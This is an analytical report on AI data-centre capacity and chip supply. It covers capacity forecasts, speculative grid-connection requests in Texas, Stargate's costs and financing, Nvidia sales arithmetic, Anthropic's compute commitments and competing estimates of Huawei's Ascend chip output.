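| Bernstein | July 2026 | Announced world capacity | Not at risk of delay or cancellation | 60–65% |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | August 2026 | 565 GW planned in the US | Built within a decade | 32% |
| Aterio, a data firm | August 2026 | 3,969 planned US sites | Under construction | 20% |

Total capacity could still be large even if most of the announced projects are never built. Van Nieuwerburgh dismisses two-thirds of the plans, but the 180 GW he expects would come on top of roughly 50 GW operating today, for about 230 GW by the mid-2030s. That is more than BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research arm, expects. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reported that BloombergNEF's July forecast for 2035 was 194 GW. Seven months earlier BloombergNEF had forecast 106 GW, which was already 36% above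 its April 2025 forecast, so its figure grew to about two and a half times its original size in 15 months.

Even estimates of the capacity operating today differ by source. Maguire's column put it at just under 15 GW in January, and Cleanview put it at 65 GW in November. Goldman Sachs' figures imply about 45 GW at the end of 2025, so the January figure must have covered only part of the industry. The difference between two firms' totals therefore doesn't show how much capacity opened between their dates.

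### The Texas queue

In April 2026, ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users. The state's record demand is about 85 GW. Data centres made up over 87% of the requests, or some 357 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 GW of data-centre demand there as "phantom". If they are right, about 46 GW is real, which is still more than half the state's record demand.

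Most of the excess can arise without anyone lying. The wait for a grid connection has reached seven to ten years in several cities, so developers apply early. The consultancy McKinsey found that developers and cloud companies submit several requests to see which one secures power first, according to ITPro's *Analysts ponder whether big tech is 'overbuilding' as AI infrastructure projects accelerate*. Landowners also submit requests to raise the value of their land, and Maguire suspects that some applicants inflate a project's size to win local subsidies or gain leverage over zoning.

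Suppose a developer wants one 500 MW campus and applies to five utilities, adding 2,500 MW to their queues. When one utility agrees, the developer builds the campus and withdraws the other four requests. The developer has built everything it wanted, yet 80% of the requested capacity has been withdrawn. If a rival hoping to host the same tenant made the same five requests, the queues held 5,000 MW for a single 500 MW load. For this reason, McKinsey warns against reading the backlog as proof of a bubble. Withdrawn requests are equally poor evidence of falling demand.

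Cancellations can also mislead, because developers who expect to lose a local vote often withdraw before it and file again in a friendlier county. Anyone counting sites records a cancellation and a new announcement, but the developer's planned computing capacity hasn't changed.

Texas tried to shorten its queue of grid connection requests with Senate Bill 6, which requires applicants to prove that they control their site, pay at least $100,000 for a grid study and accept terms under which the grid operator can cut their supply. The law tests the theory of costly signals, which suggests that the fee alone should do little, since a gigawatt of data centre costs about $30 billion, roughly 300,000 times as much. Proof of site control should work better, because a developer who files in five places must control five sites instead of the one that a real project needs.

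The results so far are modest. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative filings began to slow but give no figure, and the queue they describe is the one that remained after the law. In October, EconoTimes put requests in Texas at more than five times the state's existing electricity supply, so the queue had evidently not collapsed. ERCOT has also begun to study requests as a group, in a process called Batch Zero. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), published in November, found no evidence yet that Batch Zero was helping. It describes rules that require a minimum level of maturity as simple to impose and easy to meet. The site-control rule is of this kind, and a rule that is easy to meet spares serious developers but doesn't deter many others.

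Requiring larger financial commitments seems to have more effect. The queue of requests at AEP Ohio, a utility, shrank sharply after it introduced a special tariff for data centres. Some of the requests that dropped out must have been worth less to their owners than the money they would have had to commit. Others may have been real projects that moved to a utility with easier terms, so a shorter queue is a better guide to demand but can still overstate or understate it.

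SemiAnalysis uses a stricter test than any queue. It treats a project as past its riskiest stage once the developer has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a definite source of power and approved permits. It also looks for orders of equipment with long waiting times, since such orders require deposits. Buyers of on-site power systems now commonly pay 10% to 15% in advance to hold their place, which is far more than $100,000 for a large campus.

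Political opposition may soon stop projects that would have passed these tests. After the November elections, Cleanview counted nine states whose governor or governor-elect had promised or imposed a pause, and these states have 41% of planned US capacity. The count weakens an argument Knuhtsen and colleagues made in June, when they played down the bans and pauses that state and local politicians had proposed. They noted that Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 MW planned. Most of the governors' pledges affect projects that haven't started construction, so they could considerably lower the completion rate for the whole pipeline but barely change what opens in 2027.

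### Forecasts for 2027 and 2030

In October, *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecast that the world would add more than 50 GW of data-centre capacity in 2027, about as much as it had built in total up to 2024. The forecast was a response to Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter, who had said on a podcast that an earlier SemiAnalysis figure of 43 GW was too aggressive and guessed 25 GW instead, calling his number a hunch. The 43 GW may have been an older version of the world forecast or may have covered a smaller area, so it is also unclear what area Gerstner's guess covers.

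The strongest evidence from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues is satellite images of 40 campuses in advanced construction, which total more than 24 GW and are due for delivery in 2027. Most are more than half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already installed outside. If all 40 open on time, they will nearly match Gerstner's figure. Some will probably be late, since the last stages of fitting out often took longer than expected at Abilene, Prometheus and Nebius' New Jersey site. But SemiAnalysis is also tracking hundreds of other sites in advanced construction.

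Goldman Sachs gives 36.3 GW for the United States alone in 2027. The bank calls this capacity "scheduled", but it seems to have already subtracted expected delays. Its equivalent figure for 2026, 13.6 GW, almost exactly matches the 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter plus the 11.5 GW it expected in the rest of the year after adjusting for delays. If the bank halved developers' schedules to get the 2027 figure, their own dates for that year add up to more than 70 GW. A reader who halved the 36.3 GW would discount for delays twice and arrive at 18 GW.

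Cleanview's data allow a rough check. Goldman Sachs says building usually takes 18 to 24 months once a developer has its permits. Of the 58 GW under construction in November, about 45 GW had started before July 2026 and could open by the end of 2027 if building takes 18 months. If it takes 24, only buildings started before January 2026 will be ready, which leaves about 25 GW, assuming developers spread their starts evenly over last winter. Both figures are slightly high because some of this capacity will open before the end of 2026. Goldman Sachs' 36.3 GW falls between them. A guess of 25 GW is defensible for the United States if every building takes two years, but it looks too low for the whole world.

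The forecast depends more on construction time than on whether planned projects survive, and projects that exist only as announcements hardly affect it. CNN reported in August that JPMorgan had found about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 was not yet under construction. Very little of that can open by the end of 2027 unless developers build in about a year, which Goldman Sachs thinks heavy spending could make possible.

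BloombergNEF expects 118 GW of installed US capacity in 2030, 52% more than it forecast in December 2025, according to a forum summary titled *Latest BloombergNEF US data center capacity forecast*. Cleanview counts 65 GW operating and 58 GW under construction, a total of 123 GW. The two firms may well be counting different things, but if they aren't, developers could meet BloombergNEF's forecast by finishing the buildings they have already started, without starting any more this decade.

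Gerstner and SemiAnalysis could settle their argument at the end of 2027 by counting the capacity then running, excluding finished buildings without chips. They would first have to agree whether to count capacity worldwide or only in the United States, and whether to measure IT power or facility power. The 40 campuses allow an earlier test. SemiAnalysis has already published the images, so outsiders can check through 2027 whether each campus opens on time, and nobody can improve the result afterwards by changing the list.

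## Do chip sales and spending support the announcements?

Forecasts such as SemiAnalysis's 50 GW for 2027 assume that builders can get enough chips and money. Outsiders can check both without inspecting sites, because Nvidia and the largest cloud companies report their sales and spending every quarter.

### What a quarter of Nvidia's sales can fill

Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, and $107.6 billion of that, or 93%, came from data centres. In Epoch AI's cost model, servers and networking cost $26 billion per GW of IT power:

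$107.6 billion ÷ $26 billion per GW ≈ 4.1 GW

That is about five times the capacity of the Abilene site in one quarter. The calculation assumes that buyers use the chips for new capacity instead of replacing old chips, and that few sit in storage. If the chips enter use three months after sale, as Epoch AI usually assumes, they would start work between late October 2026 and late January 2027, most of them before the end of 2026. If the $26 billion figure is right, 4.1 GW is a minimum, because that figure also covers server and network parts sold by other companies.

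Nvidia's own figures imply less capacity. The company is helping OpenAI to lease a campus in Pike County, Ohio, and in August it estimated that the first 4.25 GW there would hold about 1.5 million of its GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. At that rate of $35 billion to $47 billion per GW, the October quarter's sales would equal 2.3 to 3.0 GW. Tom's Hardware France's *108 milliards de garanties, 200 milliards de revenus espérés* spreads the revenue over the whole 20-year lease, including upgrades, while TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA, garanzie da 100 miliardi per il mega campus di OpenAI* treats it as the revenue from one generation of chips. TecnoAndroid's interpretation is more plausible, because if the money covered four generations, Nvidia would earn only about $10 billion per GW from each.

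The Ohio campus won't open before 2028, and its chips will probably cost more per watt than the ones Nvidia sells now. A third estimate of Nvidia's sales falls between the other two. If Huang was counting dies when he forecast 20 million GPUs by the end of 2026, Nvidia expected to ship about seven million chips in the five quarters after October 2025. At Abilene's 2.06 kilowatts of IT power per chip, that averages 2.9 GW a quarter, and sales have grown since.

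Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reported that Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter and growth of roughly 75% in its next fiscal year, which nearly coincides with calendar 2027. That implies about $690 billion of data-centre sales in that year, enough for 15 to 27 GW of IT power depending on which price per gigawatt is right.

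Other makers' chips are harder to count because Google and Amazon install many of their own and report no sales figure for them, but the amounts are large. Amazon's New Carlisle campus had about 0.9 GW of IT power in March, all for its own Trainium chips, and Anthropic has arranged loans for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs in one deal. If other makers add half as much as Nvidia, the world could fill 22 to 40 GW of IT power in 2027, or roughly 26 to 56 GW of facility power.

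SemiAnalysis' forecast is near the top of that range, so it probably includes substantial space for ordinary servers or some buildings that won't get chips right away. Gerstner's guess of 25 GW is close to the bottom. Filling all of Goldman Sachs' 36.3 GW for the United States alone with AI chips would take about two-thirds of the world's new AI chips, even on the most generous assumptions.

By the same arithmetic, Musk's claimed rate of 220,000 GB300 chips a month for SpaceX comes to 660,000 a quarter, or about 1.4 GW at Abilene's power per chip. That is a third of what Nvidia sold to all data centres in the October quarter. The chips would cost about $35 billion, compared with the $47.5 billion spent by all of Nvidia's data-centre customers outside the largest cloud companies. SpaceX might manage that for a month or two, but a steady rate that high is hard to believe.

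### What Stargate's $500 billion could buy

Chip supply is no obstacle to Stargate's seven American sites. Their 9 GW of facility power is about 7 GW of IT power. At its current sales rate, Nvidia could supply enough chips to use that much power in six to nine months, and most of the sites aren't due to finish until the end of 2028. It is harder to explain why the programme costs $500 billion, when Epoch AI's prices give a total of only about $270 billion.

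OpenAI puts the cost at about $50 billion per GW, and The Information reports that Huang has estimated it can be up to that much. At $50 billion per GW, 9 GW would cost $450 billion, close to the headline figure. But if the $50 billion is for a GW of IT power, the total is about $355 billion.

Borrowing offers some evidence on which price is right. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines the loans behind Anthropic's data centres. These loans separate the cost of the chips from the cost of the buildings.

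| Source of the figure | What it covers | Billion dollars per GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's cost model | Servers and networking | 26 |
| Debt for Anthropic's TPUs | Racks of chips, "more than 1 GW" | Below 34.5 |
| Nvidia's Ohio estimate | Nvidia's sales only | 35–47 |
| Epoch AI's cost model | Buildings, land and utility works | 12 |
| Debt for Anthropic's five sites | Construction | 10.6 |
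| Epoch AI's cost model | Everything | 38 |
| Huang | Everything | Up to 50, type of power unstated |

Debt rarely covers a project's full cost, so the construction figure is consistent with $12 billion. The disagreement is almost entirely about the price of chips, which make up two-thirds of the cost.

The $500 billion may also include on-site power and replacement chips, which Epoch AI leaves out. At least three of the seven sites will burn gas on site, and the developer in Milam County, Texas, plans to build power generation and storage. Replacement chips could add far more, since a building lasts through several generations of them. The list of sites can also grow. Pike County was not among the seven that Epoch AI counted in April, and at $38 billion per GW its first 4.25 GW would add about $160 billion, taking the total to some $430 billion. Because the programme has a fixed budget but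 no fixed list of sites, it can hardly miss its headline figure, so the figure is nearly useless as a claim about capacity.

In January 2025, Musk and Altman argued over whether the money for Stargate existed. Patel and colleagues agreed with Musk that SoftBank had nowhere near enough. The project's builders have since raised money from others, one site at a time.

Oracle, which is to own the chips at five of the seven sites, said in November 2026 that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfil our contract with OpenAI". According to ABC Money's *Oracle says OpenAI deal is fully funded after final capital raise* (2026), the company had just sold $10 billion of shares and $10 billion of notes, after a $20 billion share sale earlier in its fiscal year. The five sites are planned to have about 8 GW of facility power, and at Epoch AI's prices their chips and networks would cost about $165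 billion. The $40 billion from these sales would cover about a quarter of that. The rest has to come from earlier borrowing, customers' payments, suppliers or future profits, so "fully funded" must mean that Oracle has a plan to cover the full cost, not that it already has the cash.

Much less money has gone into working computers. If Abilene reached its full 824 MW in November, it is worth about $31 billion at Epoch AI's prices, or 6% of the $500 billion. Builders have spent more than $31 billion across all seven sites, but the other six had no running capacity as of Epoch AI's April count, and most of a site's cost is due when the chips arrive.

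### What a statement commits anyone to

The Stargate announcement was a press release, which commits the speaker to almost nothing, so nobody could sue OpenAI for building 7 GW instead of 9.

In September 2025, Nvidia signed a preliminary letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI built data centres full of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's market value rose by nearly $160 billion that day, according to Hindustan Times' *How Nvidia is Backstopping America's AI Boom*. Two months later, Nvidia warned in its quarterly report that it might never reach a final agreement. In February 2026 it instead agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares, less than a third of the maximum first announced. By late October, Nvidia listed $23 billion in remaining payments under its investment commitments to all its partners combined, according to *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026).

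A signed contract can be enforced, but its conditions often matter more than its size, as with Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus. Early reports put the guarantee at $250 billion, and Nvidia's shares fell 5% (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*). The signed version is capped at $105 billion. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults on a lease, and then only the difference between a guaranteed value and what the landlord recovers by reletting or selling the building (Avcioglu, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*). Each guarantee starts only once its building is ready, and Nvidia expects the first to start in its fiscal year 2029. By 17 November it had paid nothing under any guarantee. The guarantees make it easier for a developer to borrow, but the $105 billion is a limit on possible future spending, which may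 never happen.

Companies take on legal risk for what they say in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, which is why SpaceX's filing was a better guide to Colossus 2 than Musk's posts. But a filing doesn't oblige a company to build anything. Normally only the annual accounts are fully audited, so figures for a recent quarter are a little less reliable.

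Anthropic's filing for its share sale gives the most detailed account of any AI developer's commitments, but people counted them in very different ways. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) lists two early totals. In September, Reuters reported at least $518 billion over a decade, based on a confidential draft, and in October, MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion by including potential spending. The first public version of the filing had the total blacked out. An amended version gave $895.4 billion, and another on 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

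Of Anthropic's official total of $895.4 billion in commitments, $213.8 billion carries conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), which leaves about $680 billion that is firmer. Anthropic owes at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the computers, but Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, points out that it pays only as they deliver the capacity. The filing is therefore strong evidence that a customer exists but weak evidence that the data centres will open on time. Corey Quinn, a cloud economist quoted in Mint's *Anthropic IPO*, calls it "almost a certainty" that Anthropic and Amazon will renegotiate their ten-year contract well before it ends.

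Shareholders sued CoreWeave in January 2026, after the delays at Denton, alleging that it had overstated its ability to meet demand and played down the risk of depending on one developer. Oracle bondholders sued Oracle the same month, alleging that it had failed to disclose how much more it would need to borrow for data centres. Neither complaint proves that anyone lied. Such suits make false statements to investors riskier for companies, but they are of little use to a rival, a lawmaker or a town council that believed the same statements.

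### Whether the money can last

So far, spending roughly matches the data centre capacity expected to open. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking came to 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026. With GDP a little over $31 trillion, that is an annual rate of about $440 billion, enough for about 15 GW of facility power. Goldman Sachs expected 13.6 GW to open in the United States during the year.

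Keeping up this growth will be harder. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, with about $1.1 trillion forecast for 2027. At $38 billion to $50 billion per GW, the 2027 figure would pay for 22 to 29 GW of IT power, which is within the range estimated from chip sales.

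Epoch AI compared the spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with the cash their businesses generate, using their filings from 2023 to early 2026. Spending was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Choosing a different starting point shifts that date by about a quarter. Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash flow by June, while Microsoft's wouldn't until 2028.

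The crossing means that plans for 2027 and later depend on what investors think of AI, which can change faster than construction schedules. The companies won't necessarily run out of money, because all five are profitable and can borrow or sell shares. The Decoder notes that Alphabet had already raised $85 billion in equity.

Anthropic's commitments are harder to fund than the cloud companies' because they are many times its revenue. Epoch AI used Anthropic as a test because it announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when it was earning less than $9 billion a year. By August, the plan had nearly $50 billion of debt behind it. A company created for the purpose borrowed $34.5 billion to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, and developers borrowed $15.2 billion to construct 1.43 GW of buildings. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion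 of the chip debt, and Google backed the rent on the buildings. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom supports, and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. They pay out the loan in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, with around $24 billion due by summer 2027, so the announced loan is again larger than the spending so far.

Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The evidence supports this for the next year or two, but after that, financing depends on how much debt the suppliers can support. Investors took only 13% of the chip debt without Broadcom's help. Broadcom and its partners describe the deal as the first step toward more than 20 GW by 2028. If Broadcom took on a similar exposure of up to $29 billion per gigawatt, its total would approach $600 billion, minus whatever its customers had repaid by then. In October,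 Broadcom took on up to $43 billion more for a second Anthropic deal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*.

Anthropic's next few years look manageable on its own figures. It has $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026, and it had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and unused credit to cover that. It then closed its share sale (Anthropic, 2026), which raised about $118 billion before fees, including the $26 billion placement described in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz).

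The commitments become harder to meet later, reaching $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and averaging about $117 billion a year from October 2027 onward. The cash, credit and share sale together would cover 58% of the total. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was running at about $68 billion a year. Four years at that pace would bring in more than the remaining $187 billion, though that revenue also has to cover salaries, marketing and partners' fees. Anthropic could therefore probably just about pay if its revenue stopped growing, but not if it fell by much. Revenue might fall because most customers can cut their use or leave at short notice, as Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In June, customers' firm commitments to Anthropic came to about $10.8 billion.

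### Money that appears twice

Critics call many of these deals circular because suppliers finance their own customers. Analysts at NewStreet Research estimated that OpenAI would spend $35 billion on Nvidia's chips for every $10 billion Nvidia invested in it. At that rate, the $100 billion investment in the original letter would have come back to Nvidia as part of $350 billion in sales, and OpenAI would have had to find only $250 billion elsewhere. Adding the investment to the sales, for a total of $450 billion, counts the $100 billion twice.

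*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic may pay its chip rent by issuing up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom, which would then be lending Anthropic the money for the rent. The notes' 9% interest accumulates instead of falling due in cash.

Even without circular finance, ordinary contracts can cause the same spending to be counted more than once. Anthropic's $121.3 billion commitment to Google is also part of Google's order book. When Google builds a data centre to serve Anthropic, the cost appears again in Google's capital spending, and part of that becomes sales for a chip maker. A headline total of "AI commitments" across several companies may therefore include the same building four times. Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's commitments at $540 billion, made up of $390 billion of orders with suppliers, $32 billion of agreements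 with smaller cloud companies and $118 billion of guarantees that Nvidia may never have to pay.

The chip check avoids this problem because it uses sales at a single point in the chain, where Nvidia counts each chip it sells once, whoever lent the buyer the money. The site-by-site cost of Stargate avoids it for the same reason. Circular finance can still inflate the chip check by leading customers to order chips they wouldn't otherwise have bought, but those chips exist and can run. Payment is less certain, since Nvidia's customers owed it $81 billion at the end of October, or 70% of the quarter's revenue.

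Circular deals are dangerous mainly because one company's failure can make others more likely. If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped paying, its suppliers would lose a customer and owe money on guarantees, which might leave them less to lend to other customers. An analyst who assumes that each company's plan could fail independently will therefore be too confident about the total for 2028 and later. The 2027 figure depends mostly on chips that customers have already ordered.

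## How many AI chips does China make?

Huawei is China's largest supplier of AI chips, but unlike Nvidia, it does not publish regular sales figures for its line, called Ascend. American officials, Nvidia, journalists and analysts have estimated its output, and their highest figure for 2025 was five times the lowest.

### What Congress heard

On 4 June 2025, Senator Chris Coons asked Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, how many advanced chips China would make that year. "They say they're making them and they are not," Lutnick replied, according to Rev's transcript of the hearing, *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*. Coons mentioned a newspaper report that put the number below 400,000. Lutnick said, "Yeah, I think probably closer to 200,000."

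He had just used the same number for American production, but there he meant wafers, each of which holds dozens of large dies. He also gave the planned American total as 1.2 million chips before correcting himself to wafers. Anyone who noted only the numbers would have concluded that the two countries made equal amounts.

Eight days later, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, testified to a House subcommittee. A member asked whether 200,000 was the government's formal figure and whether it covered only Huawei or every Chinese maker, according to Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Kessler answered that "Huawei Ascend chip production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according to Reuters' *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* (2025). He expected Huawei to deliver most or all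 of those chips to Chinese companies and warned lawmakers against "a false sense of security".

Kessler's statement was an upper limit for one company, but by December it had become an estimate for the whole country. McGuire wrote in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the department had said China would make 200,000 AI chips. Bloomberg, as summarised in TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China's Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025), took "advanced chips" in Lutnick's remark to include smartphone chips. That can't be right, because Huawei alone sells tens of millions of phones.

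The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. In its report to the US government, Nvidia put Huawei's sales for the year at 1 million. In September, SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated 805,000, and in 2026 Epoch AI estimated 800,000.

| Who gave the figure | Figure for 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
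| Lutnick | "Probably closer to 200,000" | Advanced chips made in China |
| Kessler | "At or below 200,000" | Huawei's capacity to make Ascends |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 300,000–400,000 | Huawei's planned production |
| The Wall Street Journal, cited by TrendForce | Over 800,000 | Huawei's deliveries of two Ascend models |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Ascends shipped |
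| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Ascends produced |
| Nvidia, cited by The Wire China | 1 million | Huawei's sales |

The market research firm IDC found that Huawei shipped more than 300,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2025, according to the Reuters story *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, by Baptista and Pan. If shipments were evenly spaced, Huawei had shipped about 270,000 by the day Kessler said it couldn't make more than 200,000 all year. IDC's category may include some older or weaker chips. But for Kessler's limit to hold, at least a third of the first half's shipments would have to be chips he wasn't counting, and Huawei would have had to ship nothing else until January.

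Nvidia's count was about 25% too high and the Commerce Department's was too low by a factor of four, and each error suited that side's position on export controls. But Nvidia's range for 2024, from 200,000 to 450,000 chips, is below the 507,000 that Patel and colleagues give for that year. Nvidia misled its audience mainly about what the chips could do.

### From wafers to chips

To estimate Huawei's output from its supply chain, analysts start with the factory that prints the dies:

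Working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

Yield is the share of dies that work. Another plant then packages the dies with memory, and some chips fail at that stage too:

Chips = working dies ÷ dies per chip × share that survive packaging

The result can't exceed the number of chips for which Huawei has enough high-bandwidth memory.

Huawei's best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 such dies. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's dies in China, doesn't publish its yield. To show how much die size matters, Epoch AI supposes that 70% of the 137-square-millimetre dies for one of Huawei's phone processors work. If flaws fall evenly across the wafer, only 18% of dies the size of the 910C's would work. A wafer would then give about 14 good dies, enough for seven chips.

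Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. On the same assumptions, about 143 dies fit on a wafer and 35% of them work, which makes 50 good dies, or 25 chips. Huawei probably accepted a smaller chip because it gets more than three times as many from each wafer.

Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month on its most advanced lines by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they called these estimates conservative. They thought Ascend production would need at most 20,000 wafers a month. At an 18% yield, that would give about 3.4 million good dies a year, enough for 1.7 million 910Cs before packaging losses. Their article puts the output at "millions of Ascend die per month", but the total would be only 1.6 million a month even if every die worked, so they presumably meant per year.

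Yield is the least certain number in the calculation, and doubling it doubles the estimate of chip output. American lawmakers don't seem to have a figure they trust. An amendment proposed in June 2026 would require a report on SMIC's monthly capacity, the share that goes to AI chips and the yield (House Rules Committee, 2026).

Huawei got dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, as well as from SMIC. TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, which Huawei obtained through a shell company in breach of American export controls. The older, weaker Ascend 910B uses one of these dies and the 910C uses two, so the stock was enough for about 2.9 million 910Bs or 1.45 million 910Cs.

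Memory set the tighter limit. Each 910C needs eight 16-gigabyte stacks of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei had. Patel and colleagues count 13 million foreign stacks that reached China, mostly from Samsung, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped seven million of them in the month between 2 December 2024, when the United States announced controls on HBM, and the date the controls took full effect.

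Once that stock ran out, Huawei would depend on Chinese memory makers, chiefly CXMT. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026:

2 million stacks ÷ 8 stacks per chip = 250,000 chips

They forecast that Huawei would make 250,000 to 300,000 of its 910C chips that year if memory was scarce, but thought it could make more than 5 million with enough memory for every die that China's advanced factories could print. The two forecasts differ by a factor of almost twenty.

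### Why the 2025 figures differ fourfold

Foreign parts probably account for most of the gap between 200,000 and 800,000. Of the 805,000 chips that Patel and colleagues give for 2025, 653,000 were 910Cs, which have two dies each. If the rest had one die each, the year's output needed about 1.5 million dies. Huawei's 2024 chips, most of them 910Bs, needed perhaps 500,000 to 750,000 more. Even if a fifth of the dies were lost in packaging, the 2.9 million from TSMC would have been enough for both years.

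SMIC may therefore have contributed very little. Patel and colleagues do count some SMIC dies, but McGuire thinks TSMC may have made nearly all the 910Bs and 910Cs. If so, 200,000 may have been about right, or even too high, for Ascends with dies made in China. Almost none of them had Chinese HBM, because CXMT was still making very little of it at the start of 2026.

This reading helps Lutnick more than Kessler. Coons had asked how many chips China would make, so Lutnick could reasonably leave out dies from Taiwan. But Kessler was describing Huawei's capacity to produce Ascends and predicting where Huawei would deliver them. The source of the dies wouldn't have mattered to customers in China who received four times as many chips as he had allowed for, and it shouldn't matter to a lawmaker who wanted to know how much computing capacity China was gaining.

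The difference between production and shipments matters much less. Chips finished in late 2024 could have shipped in 2025, but three months' output at the 2024 rate is only about 127,000 chips. Analysts often don't distinguish the two. Patel and colleagues, for example, describe the same 507,000 Ascends as Huawei's "production" and as units "shipped".

Confusing dies with chips makes the figures too high, so it can't explain why the official one was so low, but it does explain some of the others. Nvidia's report cited a stockpile of 2 to 3 million AI chips from TSMC, according to The Wire China. That closely matches the 2.9 million dies, which are enough for only half as many 910Cs. Nvidia and Lennart Heim drew opposite conclusions from the stockpile. Heim told The Wire China that Huawei would have had no reason to turn to TSMC if it could make so many chips itself.

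McGuire's survey of the estimates contains a mistake that made Huawei look weaker. He credits SemiAnalysis with a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but the firm had published a forecast of 805,000 for that year three months earlier. Its forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 was for 2026 and assumed that Huawei had only Chinese HBM. McGuire may have used an older article or confused the years. He presented 800,000 chips as an aggressive scenario, double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis's central estimate was already that high.

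### The forecast for 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, based on the memory available for each kind of chip. The last column below converts the chips to H100e, using the Ascend 950's 8-bit speed, about half an H100's. The 910C accounts for the rest of Epoch AI's total, at about 0.79 H100e per chip.

| Chip | Source of memory | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
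| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory than HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | About 880,000 |

The 910C figure starts from the 13 million foreign stacks, which hold 208 million gigabytes. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 166 million gigabytes. By the end of 2025 it had made roughly 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. If a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, these used up about 122 million gigabytes:

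(166 − 122) million GB × 80% ÷ 128 GB ≈ 280,000 chips

Epoch AI adds another 150,000 chips because some of the 2025 chips used smuggled memory, leaving more of the stockpile available. It infers the smuggled amount from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the estimate highly speculative.

Half of Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million chips comes from a news report that Huawei intended to ship 750,000 950PRs. Epoch AI points out that its total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of how many chips Huawei expects to ship, but this is weaker support than it looks because both figures draw on Huawei's plans.

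Actual shipments are better evidence, and they are consistent with a total of 1.5 million for 2026. Baptista and Pan report that Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first half of the year, by IDC's count. To reach 1.5 million, it has to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 60% more. That is a steep rise, but shipments rose by about the same proportion in 2025 if Huawei shipped 800,000 chips that year, a little over 300,000 of them by June.

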